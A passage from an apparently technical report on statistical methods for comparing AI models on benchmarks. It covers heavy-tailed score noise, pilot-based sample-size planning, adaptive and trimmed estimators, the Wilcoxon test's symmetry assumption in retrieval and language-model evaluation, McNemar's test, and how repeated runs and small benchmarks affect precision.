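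An evaluator can also test the two parts separately, comparing failure rates in one test and the scores of successful runs in the other. If each test has a false-positive rate of 2.5%, which keeps the combined rate within 5%, the evaluator needs about 245 pairs to detect the improvement in successful runs and about 705 to detect the reduction in failures. If half of the one-point gain comes from each source, 780 pairs give roughly 78% power, close to the t-test's 80%. Power is lowest, at about 65%, when about 30% of the gain comes from better successful runs and 70% from fewer failures, but the separate tests can show which kind of change took place.

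Wiedmann and colleagues split their scores in a similar way, using a hurdle model. The first part of the analysis covers whether each completed run clears a minimum score, and the second includes only the runs that do. The second part needs care because the runs that succeed under one model may be a different mix from those that succeed under another. When the smallest model got more time, it finished more often but its average score fell. The fall disappeared when the comparison covered only configurations with at least three completed runs at every time limit, so part of it came from weak runs that would not have finished with less time.

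### What a small pilot misses

The evaluator usually estimates σ from a pilot, a small trial comparison before the main one. Rare failures make this estimate unreliable. In the example above, 40% of 30-pair pilots contain no failures (0.97³⁰). In that case, the evaluator estimates σ at about 5 points and plans for 196 pairs. The true standard deviation is 10 points, so the power is 29% instead of the intended 80%. Another 37% of pilots contain exactly one failure and lead to nearly the right sample size. The remaining 23% contain two or more and lead to samples about twice as large as necessary, or larger.

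The general rule involves kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. The relative error of a variance estimated from m observations is roughly

√((kurtosis − 1)/m).

The planned sample size is proportional to the estimated variance and therefore has the same relative error. With m = 30, that error is 26% for Gaussian noise, 52% for Student t noise with 5 degrees of freedom (kurtosis 9) and 78% for the example with failures (kurtosis 19). For Student t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, the kurtosis is infinite and the rule does not apply. A pilot therefore gives the least reliable plan for the distributions that offer the largest savings.

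A larger pilot helps, but if 3% of pairs contain a failure, an evaluator needs about 100 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Estimating the failure rate from old logs, which may cover thousands of runs, often takes less compute, and the pilot is then needed only to estimate the spread of the successful runs. Adding the contributions from pairs without and with a failure gives a variance of 0.97 × 5² + 0.03 × 50² ≈ 99.

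### How heavy the tails are

Papers on AI evaluation commonly give standard deviations and confidence intervals, but seldom kurtosis or a tail index. The tail index is the exponent α when the chance of a value beyond x falls off as 1/x^α, and for a Student t distribution it equals the degrees of freedom. With few published measurements, there is little basis for assuming 3 or 5 degrees of freedom for any particular benchmark, so the savings of 50% and 20% at the start of this section are illustrations.

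Heavy tails are hard to detect with only a few runs per task. In a sample of five, kurtosis can't exceed 3.25, only slightly above the Gaussian value of 3, even when four values are equal and the fifth is a million times larger (own calculation). Pooling the runs of many configurations gives a bigger sample, but if their spreads differ, the pool can have heavy tails even when each configuration's scores are Gaussian. Wiedmann and colleagues found that spreads do differ, with higher-scoring configurations varying less.

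When heavy tails arise because some tasks are noisier than others, an evaluator who knows which tasks are noisy can give them less weight. Suppose the paired differences have a standard deviation of 2 points on half the tasks and 14 on the other half, which gives 10 overall. Weighting each task by the inverse of its variance reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a one-point shift from 785 to 62 (own calculation). But this assumes that the shift is the same on every task. Tasks with no noise are often those that a model always solves or never solves, and a slightly better model may not improve on these at all.

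Kurtosis is a poor guide to the possible saving. The house prices in *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Athey, Bickel and colleagues, 2021) have a kurtosis of 9.5, almost the same as Student t noise with 5 degrees of freedom. But their standardised Fisher information J is about 3.7 (own calculation from the paper's results), compared with 1.25 for the Student t. J depends on how steeply the density rises and falls everywhere, including in the middle, where two distributions with similar tails can differ greatly.

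Tail weight also depends on the evaluator's choice of scale. On one task in *Accelerate Bench*, three runs of the same agent made the program between 28.9 and 36.7 times faster. An average of speed-ups across tasks would depend heavily on this one. On the benchmark's reward scale, the same three runs differ by only 0.7 points out of 100 (own calculation), because the reward measures the fraction of running time saved, which was close to 1 in all three. An evaluator who uses the reward removes the long upper tail before any statistical analysis, but also decides that going from 29 to 37 times faster hardly matters.

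### Infinite variance

Some noise distributions have no finite variance, so the Gaussian plan can't be used for them. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, which is the Student t with 1 degree of freedom. Its density is proportional to 1/(s² + x²), where s sets the spread, and half of all values fall within s of the centre. The average of n Cauchy observations has the same distribution as a single one, so asking more questions doesn't make the average more precise. The variance estimated from a pilot also tends to grow without limit as the pilot gets larger, and so does the number of questions the plan requires.

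The Fisher information is nevertheless finite. For Cauchy noise I = 1/(2s²), and the condition δ√(nI) = 1.96 + 0.84 gives

n ≈ 15.7 s²/δ².

If half the differences are within 5 points of the centre, the best test detects a one-point shift with 393 pairs, and a test based on the median needs about 484 (own calculations). J is infinite here only because it compares the best test with one based on the average, which is useless in this case.

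Running times and costs could in principle have infinite variance, but benchmarks nearly always impose a time limit or a budget, which cuts off the tail. The variance is then finite and depends on the cut-off. With a tail index of 1.5, for instance, doubling an already long time limit would multiply the variance by about 1.4 (own calculation). A variance estimated under a 10-minute limit is therefore no basis for planning a comparison under a 20-minute one.

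### Estimating the shape from the data

So far the best test has required the noise density f, which nobody knows for a real benchmark. Online businesses have the same difficulty when they test website changes, because a few customers spend far more than the rest. Athey and colleagues cite an advertising example in which customers spend 7 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 75 dollars. Detecting a profitable increase of 35 cents with the usual test requires 1.4 million customers.

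Their setting has two separate groups instead of pairs. It corresponds to an unpaired evaluation, with each model on its own set of runs. If the two groups' distributions differ only by a shift, and a share p of the n observations is in the first group, no regular estimate of the shift can have a large-sample variance below

1/(n p(1 − p) I).

The difference in means has variance σ²/(n p(1 − p)), which is larger by the factor J. Athey and colleagues prove that an estimator can reach the lower limit in large samples without knowing f in advance. Statisticians call such an estimator adaptive. It works in four steps:

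1. Split the data at random into halves A and B.
2. In half B, take the difference between the groups' medians as a rough estimate of the shift. Estimate the density, its slope and the Fisher information from the control group.
3. In half A, line up the two groups using the rough estimate, apply the estimated nonlinearity −f′/f to every observation and average the results within each group. The difference between these averages, divided by the estimated information, is the correction to the rough estimate.
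4. Repeat with the halves exchanged, and average the two answers.

Errors in the estimated density do little harm because they affect both groups alike. Once the groups are aligned, even the wrong nonlinearity has the same average in both, so the two averages cancel when subtracted.

In simulations with 10,000 observations per group, the adaptive estimator's standard deviation came close to the smallest possible for every shape. The table gives each estimate's standard deviation divided by this limit. For house prices the limit is itself an estimate, so the ratio can fall below 1.

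| Data | Difference in means | Difference in medians | Adaptive estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Laplace | 1.43 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| Cauchy | 6,357 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| House prices | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0.97 |

For the house prices, the difference in means had a standard deviation of 1,871 dollars, compared with 941 dollars for the adaptive estimator. The difference in means would need about four times as much data to match the adaptive estimator's precision (own calculation). On Gaussian data the adaptive estimator was almost as precise as the difference in means, so an evaluator with samples of this size would risk little by using it routinely.

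Estimating the slope of a density takes far more data than estimating an average, and most AI evaluations have far fewer than 20,000 observations. Results at that size don't show that the method works for 300. A simpler alternative is the trimmed mean, which discards a fraction of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The evaluator chooses the fraction that minimises the estimated variance of the trimmed mean. In the same simulations, the standard deviation of this estimate was within 8% of the smallest possible for all four kinds of data.

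Trimming also suits paired differences. The method relies on symmetry here, because a single list of differences has no second group to cancel errors in the estimated shape. If the two models' scores on each question are independent draws from the same distribution, differences of +x and −x are equally likely, so trimming equally from both ends introduces no bias when there is no real change.

### When the change is not constant

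The adaptive estimator's precision depends on the assumption that every part of the distribution moves by the same amount. Without that assumption, it estimates roughly a weighted average of the gaps between matching quantiles of the two groups (10th percentile against 10th percentile, and so on), rather than the difference in means. The weight on each gap is proportional to the downward curvature of log f at that quantile. For Gaussian noise, every quantile gets the same weight, which gives the difference in means. For Laplace noise, all the weight falls on the median, and for Cauchy noise, the quantiles outside the middle half get negative weights.

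Athey and colleagues include a case where the adaptive estimate is badly biased. They compared the hospital costs of men with pneumonia who had been using drugs called alpha blockers with the costs of those who had not. Each simulated sample had 200 users and 3,565 non-users. The adaptive estimate had a standard deviation of 682 dollars, against 4,567 for the difference in sample means. But it was off by 3,928 dollars on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference in means only 1% of the time, compared with 93% for the ordinary intervals. Its typical error was still slightly smaller, because the difference in sample means varied so much between samples.

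When applied to the logarithm of cost instead, both methods gave intervals with the intended 95% coverage, and the adaptive one needed about a quarter less data (own calculation). A single shift also described the difference between the groups much better on that scale.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether anything has changed can likewise use an adaptive test in large samples, because if two distributions are identical, any weighted average of the differences between their quantiles is zero. Using the test to report how many points the average moved requires evidence that the change is close to a constant shift. There is good reason to doubt a constant shift when failed runs receive a reward of zero, because they stay at zero however much the successful runs improve.

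### Training a detector on noise alone

When the shape of the noise is unknown, the nonlinearity can also be learned directly, without estimating a density. Zschetzsche, Weimar and colleagues (2026) do this with a small neural network in *Detection of weak signals under arbitrary noise distributions*. Their method needs only recordings of noise. It adds a tiny artificial signal to one copy of each recording, subtracts the same signal from another, and measures the difference in the network's average output between the two. Training maximises the square of this difference divided by the output's variance. For independent observations and a constant signal, this ratio is the efficacy ξ from the previous section, which can't exceed I and reaches it only for multiples of the optimal nonlinearity. A network that maximises the ratio has therefore learned that function. The method also covers noise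 whose neighbouring values depend on each other, where the best nonlinearity takes several readings at once.

In simulated Cauchy noise, the trained detector nearly matched the theoretical optimum for sequences of 1,024 readings but fell short of it for sequences of 128. Zschetzsche and colleagues then took 10,000 readings from a magnetic sensor, with roughly Gaussian background noise and sharp geomagnetic spikes. They cut the readings into 78 sequences of 128 and added a weak periodic signal with about 1/350 of the noise's power (own conversion). The trained detector clearly beat three standard ones: a sign detector, one that capped values at three standard deviations, and one designed for Gaussian noise. The method assumes that the signal adds to the noise, and their network also assumes that the noise is symmetric and has statistical properties that don't change over time.

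AI evaluators could produce noise-only data by running an unchanged model twice on each question and subtracting one score from the other. They could then add an artificial shift to the differences, as Zschetzsche and colleagues did. This takes little compute for short questions, and ten answers to each of 1,000 questions give 5,000 separate differences. Agent tasks take much more compute. Two runs of all 32 tasks in *Accelerate Bench* can take up to 512 hours of agent time and give only 32 differences (own calculations).

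Repeated runs have a more basic limitation, because they show only prediction noise. In Miller's notation, the difference between models A and B on question i is

d_i = (x_A,i − x_B,i) + (ε_A,i − ε_B,i).

Subtracting two runs of model A leaves only the second bracket, with A's noise in place of B's. The first bracket, how much better or worse A is than B on that question, never appears in the training data. Its variation from question to question is the data noise, which an evaluator can't ignore when comparing two models on a wider population of questions. If prediction noise makes up a quarter of the total variance in the running example, the differences between repeated runs will have a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10. A t-test planned from those differences would use 196 questions when it needs 785.

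## Retrieval benchmarks and the Wilcoxon test

An evaluator with too little data to estimate the shape of the noise can use a rank-based test, which needs only the signs of the differences and their order by size. The best known is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Researchers who compare search systems have argued for decades about whether it suits their data.

Retrieval benchmarks resemble those for language models. At TREC, a series of retrieval evaluations run by NIST, every search system handles the same queries, called topics, and gets a score on each. One common score is average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and rises when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results. Most collections have only 50 topics, and the differences between two systems' scores are often far from Gaussian. In *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic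 (2019) cite survey results showing that about 65% of papers used the t-test and about 25% used the Wilcoxon test.

### How the test works

The Wilcoxon test has four steps:

1. Subtract one system's score from the other's on each topic, and drop any difference of exactly zero.
2. Rank the remaining n differences by size, ignoring their signs, so that the smallest gets rank 1 and the largest gets rank n.
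3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences. Call the total W.
4. Compare W with the totals that would arise if each rank were equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative difference.

If the assumption in step 4 holds, W has mean n(n + 1)/4 and variance n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24, and it is roughly Gaussian unless n is small.

In the course handout *Stat 5102 Notes*, Geyer (2003) works through an example with 15 differences, ranked by absolute size. Three are negative (−4.7, −6.9 and −7.8), with ranks 2, 4 and 5. All 15 ranks add up to 120, so W, the sum of the positive differences' ranks, is 120 − 11 = 109, compared with an expected 60. A result at least this extreme in either direction would occur by chance 0.3% of the time. The t-test also gives 0.3%, while the sign test gives 3.5%.

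Step 4 requires symmetry, meaning that a difference of any size must be as likely to be positive as negative. For example, +5 must be as likely as −5, but the step doesn't require the noise density.

### Efficiency under a pure shift

In large samples, the Wilcoxon test acts like one of the detectors described earlier, which apply a function g to each observation and add up the results. Its function is g(x) = 2F(x) − 1, where F(x) is the probability that the noise falls below x. This function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so it limits the influence of extreme differences. For this choice, E[g g_opt] = 2∫f² dx and E[g²] = 1/3, and the efficacy is

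ξ = 12 (∫ f(x)² dx)².

The average has efficacy 1/σ², so the Wilcoxon test's asymptotic relative efficiency against the t-test is 12σ²(∫f² dx)². The variance formulas in Geyer's notes give the same ratio. The table applies this ratio to the running example (σ = 10 points, a true shift of 1 point), where the t-test needs 785 questions. The question counts are this report's own calculations, rounded up.

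| Noise shape | Efficiency against the t-test | Questions, Wilcoxon test | Questions, best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.955 | 822 | 785 |
| Logistic | 1.10 | 716 | 716 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.24 | 633 | 628 |
| Laplace | 1.5 | 524 | 393 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.90 | 414 | 393 |

The Wilcoxon test's nonlinearity, 2F(x) − 1, is optimal for logistic noise, so no test does better. For Student t noise with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, the Wilcoxon test needs at most about 5% more samples than the best possible test, and it does not require knowing the density.

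The Wilcoxon test also can't do much worse than the t-test. In *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, Hodges and Lehmann (1956) showed that its efficiency relative to the t-test is at least 0.864 for any symmetric distribution. In the running example, it would therefore need 909 questions instead of 785 in the worst case (own calculation). The possible gain has no upper limit. If the differences are symmetric and the change is a constant shift, an evaluator who suspects heavy tails has little reason to avoid the Wilcoxon test.

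### What happens without symmetry

Suppose that a new model scores 9 points higher than the old one on 10% of tasks and 1 point lower on the other 90%. Its average is unchanged, because 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. An evaluator runs both models on 100 tasks and happens to get exactly ten gains. If a tiny random amount added to each difference breaks the ties, the losses occupy ranks 1 to 90 and the gains ranks 91 to 100, so W is 955. Symmetric differences would give an average W of 2,525 with a standard deviation of 291. The result is therefore

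z = (955 − 2,525)/291 ≈ −5.4,

and the Wilcoxon test reports a highly significant loss. (The figures for this example are own calculations.)

The test indicates a loss whenever a sample has 21 or fewer gains, which happens in more than 99.9% of samples. The t-test wrongly indicates a change in about 7% of samples, close to the intended 5%.

If the ten gains were 90 points each instead of 9, the new model's average would be 8.1 points higher than the old one's. The t-test would then show a significant gain (t ≈ 3), but the Wilcoxon test would give the same result as before, a significant loss.

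Collecting more data makes the problem worse. As Geyer notes, W equals the number of pairs of differences whose average is positive, where each difference also forms a pair with itself. In large samples, the test therefore checks whether the average of two randomly chosen differences is positive half the time. If P is the probability that it is positive, then

z ≈ √(3n) (P − 1/2).

In the example, the average of two differences is positive unless both are losses, so P = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With 100 tasks, z is again about −5.4. Since z grows with √n, an asymmetry too small to matter with 50 questions can make a false result almost certain with 5,000.

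### How asymmetric retrieval scores are

Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, argues that retrieval researchers adopted the test because of misleading advice. Of the 25 statistics textbooks he reviewed, 18 say that non-parametric methods, which include the Wilcoxon test, avoid some kind of assumption, and nine call them "distribution-free". Only about half mention that the Wilcoxon test assumes symmetry, and ten discuss how the t-test behaves in large samples. A reader who sees lopsided scores may therefore switch from the t-test to the Wilcoxon test, even though the t-test is the one that tolerates them.

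Urbano measured the asymmetry of score differences in 53,703 pairs of systems, drawn from 1,209 sets of results submitted to recent TREC evaluations. He used skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution. Absolute skewness was above about 0.5 in half of the pairs, above 1 in a quarter and above 1.5 in a tenth. Samples of 50 topics can look skewed by chance, especially when the tails are heavy, but these values were well above what symmetric distributions with equally heavy tails would produce.

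Urbano then simulated differences with a true mean of zero and these levels of skewness, drawing 100,000 samples for each setting. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each test produced a false positive. The intended rate was 5%.

| Skewness | t-test, n = 50 | t-test, n = 500 | t-test, n = 5,000 | Wilcoxon, n = 50 | Wilcoxon, n = 500 | Wilcoxon, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
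| 0.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 15.6 | 84.1 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 45.2 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 14.1 | 75.7 | 100 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 31.6 | 99.2 | 100 |

For a typical pair of search systems and 50 topics, the Wilcoxon test's error rate of 6.1% is a minor problem. With the same skewness, the test would be nearly useless for comparing averages on a benchmark of several thousand questions, a common size for language model benchmarks.

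In Urbano's simulations, when the differences were heavy-tailed but symmetric and there were at least 50 topics, the false positive rates of both tests stayed between 4.5% and 5.1%, even at an extreme kurtosis of 33. An evaluator therefore doesn't need the Wilcoxon test to control false positives when tails are heavy. The reason to use it is its extra power, which the simulations did not measure.

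### Why the simulation studies disagree

Several studies instead recommend the Wilcoxon test. In *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2020), Parapar, Losada and colleagues built statistical models of search systems from five TREC collections. They measured false positives by comparing two sets of results generated from the same model, and measured power by improving the model behind one set. The Wilcoxon test kept its false-positive rate close to 5% and detected improvements more often than the t-test. In *Testing the Tests* (2021), Parapar, Losada and Barreiro used a different simulation and again found the Wilcoxon test the most reliable.

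Urbano and colleagues (2019) simulated more than 500 million significance tests and favoured the t-test. The Wilcoxon test had slightly more power on some measures, including average precision, but it also produced too many false positives, and more of them as the number of topics increased. It was also more likely than the t-test to find a significant difference in the wrong direction. Even with the t-test, about 7% of significant results favoured the worse system when the true difference in average precision was 0.01 and there were 50 topics.

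The two groups simulated different kinds of "no difference". Parapar and colleagues simulated running one system twice on the same topics. The two runs are interchangeable, so the distribution of their score differences must be symmetric around zero. Urbano and colleagues simulated two systems with the same overall distribution of scores on new topics. Such systems can do well on different topics even when their average scores are equal, so their score differences can be asymmetric.

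Parapar and colleagues also argued that Urbano's group had favoured the t-test by drawing scores from standard families of distributions. Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021) checked this in *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate* by reanalysing the 2019 data. The t-test did about equally well whichever family the scores came from, including flexible ones fitted closely to the data. For average precision, the Wilcoxon test's excess errors came mainly from one of the formulas used to link the two systems' scores, the only one that allowed asymmetric differences. With that formula, the test's estimated false-positive rate was 15%. Since most of the simulated pairs used symmetric formulas, the 2019 study had if anything understated the Wilcoxon test's error rate.

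In AI benchmark terms, the simulation by Parapar and colleagues contains only prediction noise, while the one by Urbano and colleagues also includes data noise. The Wilcoxon test therefore has the right false-positive rate for checking whether a model has changed on a fixed set of prompts, provided the answers are independent. It can fail when used to compare two different models' averages over a wider population of questions.

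*Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025), the latest study in favour of the Wilcoxon test, is not conclusive. It compared several systems at once and recommended the test together with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Besides simulations, it used real scores of 35 sets of results on 687 topics. It treated two systems as truly different if their averages over all the topics differed by more than 0.05%, which was true of 590 of the 595 pairs. On smaller samples of topics, the Wilcoxon test found more of these differences than the t-test. But with almost no equal pairs, the study couldn't measure false positives on real data, and a detection caused by asymmetry in the score differences could count as correct.

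### Mean, median or centre

In a symmetric distribution, the median equals the mean (if the mean exists), and a constant shift moves both by the same amount. The t-test, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test then all test for the same shift, so an evaluator can choose whichever has the most power.

When the differences are not distributed symmetrically, the tests concern different quantities. The t-test concerns the mean, the sign test the median, and the Wilcoxon test the pseudomedian, which is the median of the average of two randomly chosen differences. In the example with ten gains, the mean is 0, while the median and the pseudomedian are both about −1. The Wilcoxon result is correct for the pseudomedian, which is below zero, and is misleading only if the evaluator wanted to know about the mean. The test's extra power may likewise be power to detect a change in a quantity other than the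 one the evaluator wanted to measure. Trimmed means and adaptive estimators carry the same risk.

The right quantity depends on the decision. A company that will run the new model on thousands of tasks accumulates all the gains and losses, so it should look at the mean. Someone with a single task may care more that the new model is slightly worse nine times out of ten. Few people would need the pseudomedian of an asymmetric distribution, and Geyer advises against estimating it. Benchmark results are usually averages, so a claim that a model's result has changed is usually a claim about the mean. An evaluator who uses the Wilcoxon test to check such a claim needs evidence that the differences are symmetric.

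### Current practice with language models

Some guidance for language-model evaluators repeats the advice that Urbano criticises. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) presents open-source software for evaluations with hundreds of thousands of examples or more. It recommends the paired t-test for continuous scores that look Gaussian and the Wilcoxon test for those that don't, at any sample size. The choice depends partly on the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether data are Gaussian. The recommendations don't mention symmetry.

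This is risky at the scale for which Mitra designed the software. With so much data, a check for Gaussian shape can detect trivial departures and lead the evaluator to choose the Wilcoxon test. With 100,000 examples, that test will report a false change at least half the time if the average of two random differences has a 49.6% chance of being positive instead of 50% (own calculation). The t-test would be safe here, since its Gaussian assumption holds in large samples, according to Mitra's own description.

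*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared the Wilcoxon test with the t-test on real language-model data. It ranked 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. For each model, it counted how many others were significantly better or worse, which gave a range of plausible ranks. It did this with single answers, prompt wordings and subjects as the unit of analysis. The Wilcoxon test gave the same ranges as the t-test for answers and wordings, but different ones for subjects.

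The tests' agreement on single answers may not extend to other data. The difference between two models on a single answer is −1, 0 or 1, so a mean of zero requires equal numbers of gains and losses, which makes the distribution symmetric. The difference between their accuracies on a whole subject can take many values, and one model may be far ahead in a few subjects and slightly behind in the rest. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a robust or non-parametric test, such as the Wilcoxon test, when differences are not Gaussian "or even symmetric". But they define a model's true rank by its average score, and without symmetry the Wilcoxon test may rank the models by something other than the average.

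## Right-or-wrong questions and repeated runs of coding agents

Most language-model benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, so each score is either 0 or 1. Although these scores are far from Gaussian, a test designed for their true distribution does not reduce the amount of data needed, because the average is already the best summary of such data. An evaluator who wants to detect smaller changes needs more or better data.

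### Why accuracy leaves nothing to gain

Let p be the probability that a model answers a randomly chosen question correctly. The score s is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the log-probability of a score is s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is

(s − p)/(p(1 − p)).

This derivative does the job that the optimal nonlinearity did for a location shift. It averages zero, and its variance is the Fisher information of a success probability:

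I = 1/(p(1 − p)).

The variance of the score is p(1 − p), so variance times information is exactly 1, as it is for Gaussian noise. The ordinary accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), the smallest possible for any unbiased estimate of p from n answers.

A nonlinear detector gains by giving large observations more or less weight than a plain sum would. It cannot do this when each score s is either 0 or 1, because any function of s is then a straight line, g(s) = g(0) + [g(1) − g(0)]s. The sum of g over the data therefore depends only on the number of right answers, whatever g the evaluator chooses.

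Weighting questions by difficulty doesn't help detect a new model whose log-odds of a right answer, log(p_i/(1 − p_i)), are higher than the old model's by the same small amount on every question. If we know the old model's chance p_i on each question, the locally optimal detector is the sum of s_i − p_i, which again counts right answers with equal weights (own calculation). Unequal weights would help only if the improvement followed some other pattern that the evaluator knew beforehand.

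### Counting disagreements

When two models answer the same questions, each paired difference is 1 (only A is right), −1 (only B is right) or 0. Let q_A and q_B be the shares of questions in the first two groups. The true difference is δ = q_A − q_B, and the models disagree on a share q = q_A + q_B. Since d² is 1 on every disagreement and 0 elsewhere,

Var(d) = q − δ² ≈ q

when the difference is small. Putting q into the Gaussian plan gives a minimum detectable effect of

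2.80 √(q/n).

With 500 questions and 20% disagreement, the smallest detectable difference is 2.80 × √(0.2/500), or 5.6 points. A different test wouldn't have more power on paired results either. For a given disagreement rate q, each question provides 1/q of information about a small δ, so variance times information is again 1 (own calculation).

The usual test for such data is McNemar's test, which looks only at the disagreements. If A alone is right on b questions and B alone on c, and the models are equally good, then b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses this exact form. For larger counts, the test statistic is approximately

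z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

which is nearly the same as the average difference divided by its standard error. Wang shows that the sign test and the bootstrap (which resamples the questions at random) also agree with it, apart from a slight approximation. The Wilcoxon test joins them, because all the non-zero differences have the same size and therefore share the same rank. The choice between these tests, so important for retrieval scores, hardly matters here.

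The exact and approximate versions can disagree at the margin. In the example with 100 disagreements, a 60–40 split gives z = 2.0, which is significant, but the exact test gives a p-value of 0.057 and requires 61–39. Its power against a true difference of 5.6 points is about 77% instead of 80%. With five disagreements or fewer, the exact test can't reach significance at the 5% level even if one model wins them all. (These are own calculations.)

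The share of questions on which only one of two systems is right matters as much as the number of questions, so a smaller gap can be better evidence than a larger one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of helping models answer questions about long videos. Adding evidence to the prompt changed whether the answer was right on only 2.5 to 7.5% of questions. A 3.0-point gain from this method was therefore more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames, which changed more of the results. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulates power from the test size, the expected difference and the expected share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong.

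The formula fails when disagreements are few. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items, and its top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of them. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 3.6 points. The gap between two systems cannot exceed the share of items on which they disagree, so one system would have to win all of the dozen or so disagreements to reach that effect. For a single language, with about 26 items and 25% disagreement, the formula gives 34 points, which is impossible because it exceeds the 25% disagreement. *PolyRoute* is right not to rank systems within a language, but an evaluator with so few disagreements should calculate the power from the exact test.

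### How noisy paired comparisons are

An evaluator seldom knows the disagreement share before running the comparison. Wang, in work first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measured the noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many right-or-wrong benchmarks. For most pairs with similar accuracy p, the variance of the paired differences was close to

p(1 − p),

the variance of a single model's score. An unpaired comparison has twice that variance, so pairing typically halves the number of questions needed. The rule predicts 20% disagreement at 72% accuracy and 9% at 90% (own calculation). Exceptions include multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing.

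Wang explains the rule with an idealised case. Suppose two models answer independently and have the same chance u of solving a question. The variance of the difference between their scores on that question is 2u(1 − u). If u varies between questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most values of u near 0 or 1, the variance averages to p(1 − p). In this case all the noise in the comparison is prediction noise, and repeated answers could remove it entirely.

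Real pairs of models also have data noise, but usually less of it than prediction noise. For pairs of finished models on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. For two training runs that started from the same model, tested on SWE-bench Verified (500 software problems from GitHub, with automated tests to check the agent's repair), the standard error from data noise was about a sixth as large as that from prediction noise. Averaging results over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) raised the z-score for these two runs from 1.7 to 3.5.

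The table applies these ratios to the example of 500 questions and 20% disagreement. It shows the minimum detectable effect in points (own calculations).

| Answers per question | Data noise half of prediction noise | Data noise a sixth of prediction noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The gain depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, with about the same total noise at both temperatures.

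Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems with each of two prompts. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval around a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. These figures are for single scores, which helps explain why they seem to contradict Wang. Differences in difficulty made up about three quarters of the variance of a single answer's score. Repetition can't reduce that part, but pairing cancels much of it. The temperature of 0.3 also kept prediction noise low. Even with paired comparisons and five runs, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking remained unresolved, because 99 problems leave a good deal of data noise.

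Zhou and colleagues also considered the cost of new problems. If new problems were free, one answer per problem would always be the best use of a budget. On their benchmark, collecting repeated answers to the same problem becomes worthwhile once a new problem, including its tests, costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model answer.

Averaging repeated runs allows scores between 0 and 1, such as 0.3 or 0.9 over ten runs, but this wider range of scores doesn't make a nonlinear test useful. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so most averaged differences between similar models will be near zero, with a few large ones. A test that gave less weight to the large differences would discount the problems on which the models differ.

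Averaging also measures something narrower than some evaluators intend. Wang gives an example in which model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B has a 61% chance. Enough repeated runs will show that B is better. But if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%.

### Small benchmarks

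The number of right answers contains all the information about p, but an evaluator can still calculate the wrong interval from it. Bowyer and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated data sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1. The usual 95% interval contains the true accuracy too rarely, as the earlier figure of 92.5% at 100 questions showed. Bootstrap intervals had the same problem.

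They recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p that a test on the data would not reject, with the standard error calculated from p instead of estimated from the sample. The Bayesian interval is based on a prior in which all accuracies are equally likely. After S right answers out of N, the accuracy has the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true accuracy at least as often as it should, but it is wider than necessary. The table shows each method's interval for 20 questions (own calculations, rounded to whole percentages).

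| Method | 18 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Gaussian interval | 77 to 103% | 100 to 100% |
| Wilson | 70 to 97% | 84 to 100% |
| Bayesian | 70 to 97% | 84 to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68 to 99% | 83 to 100% |

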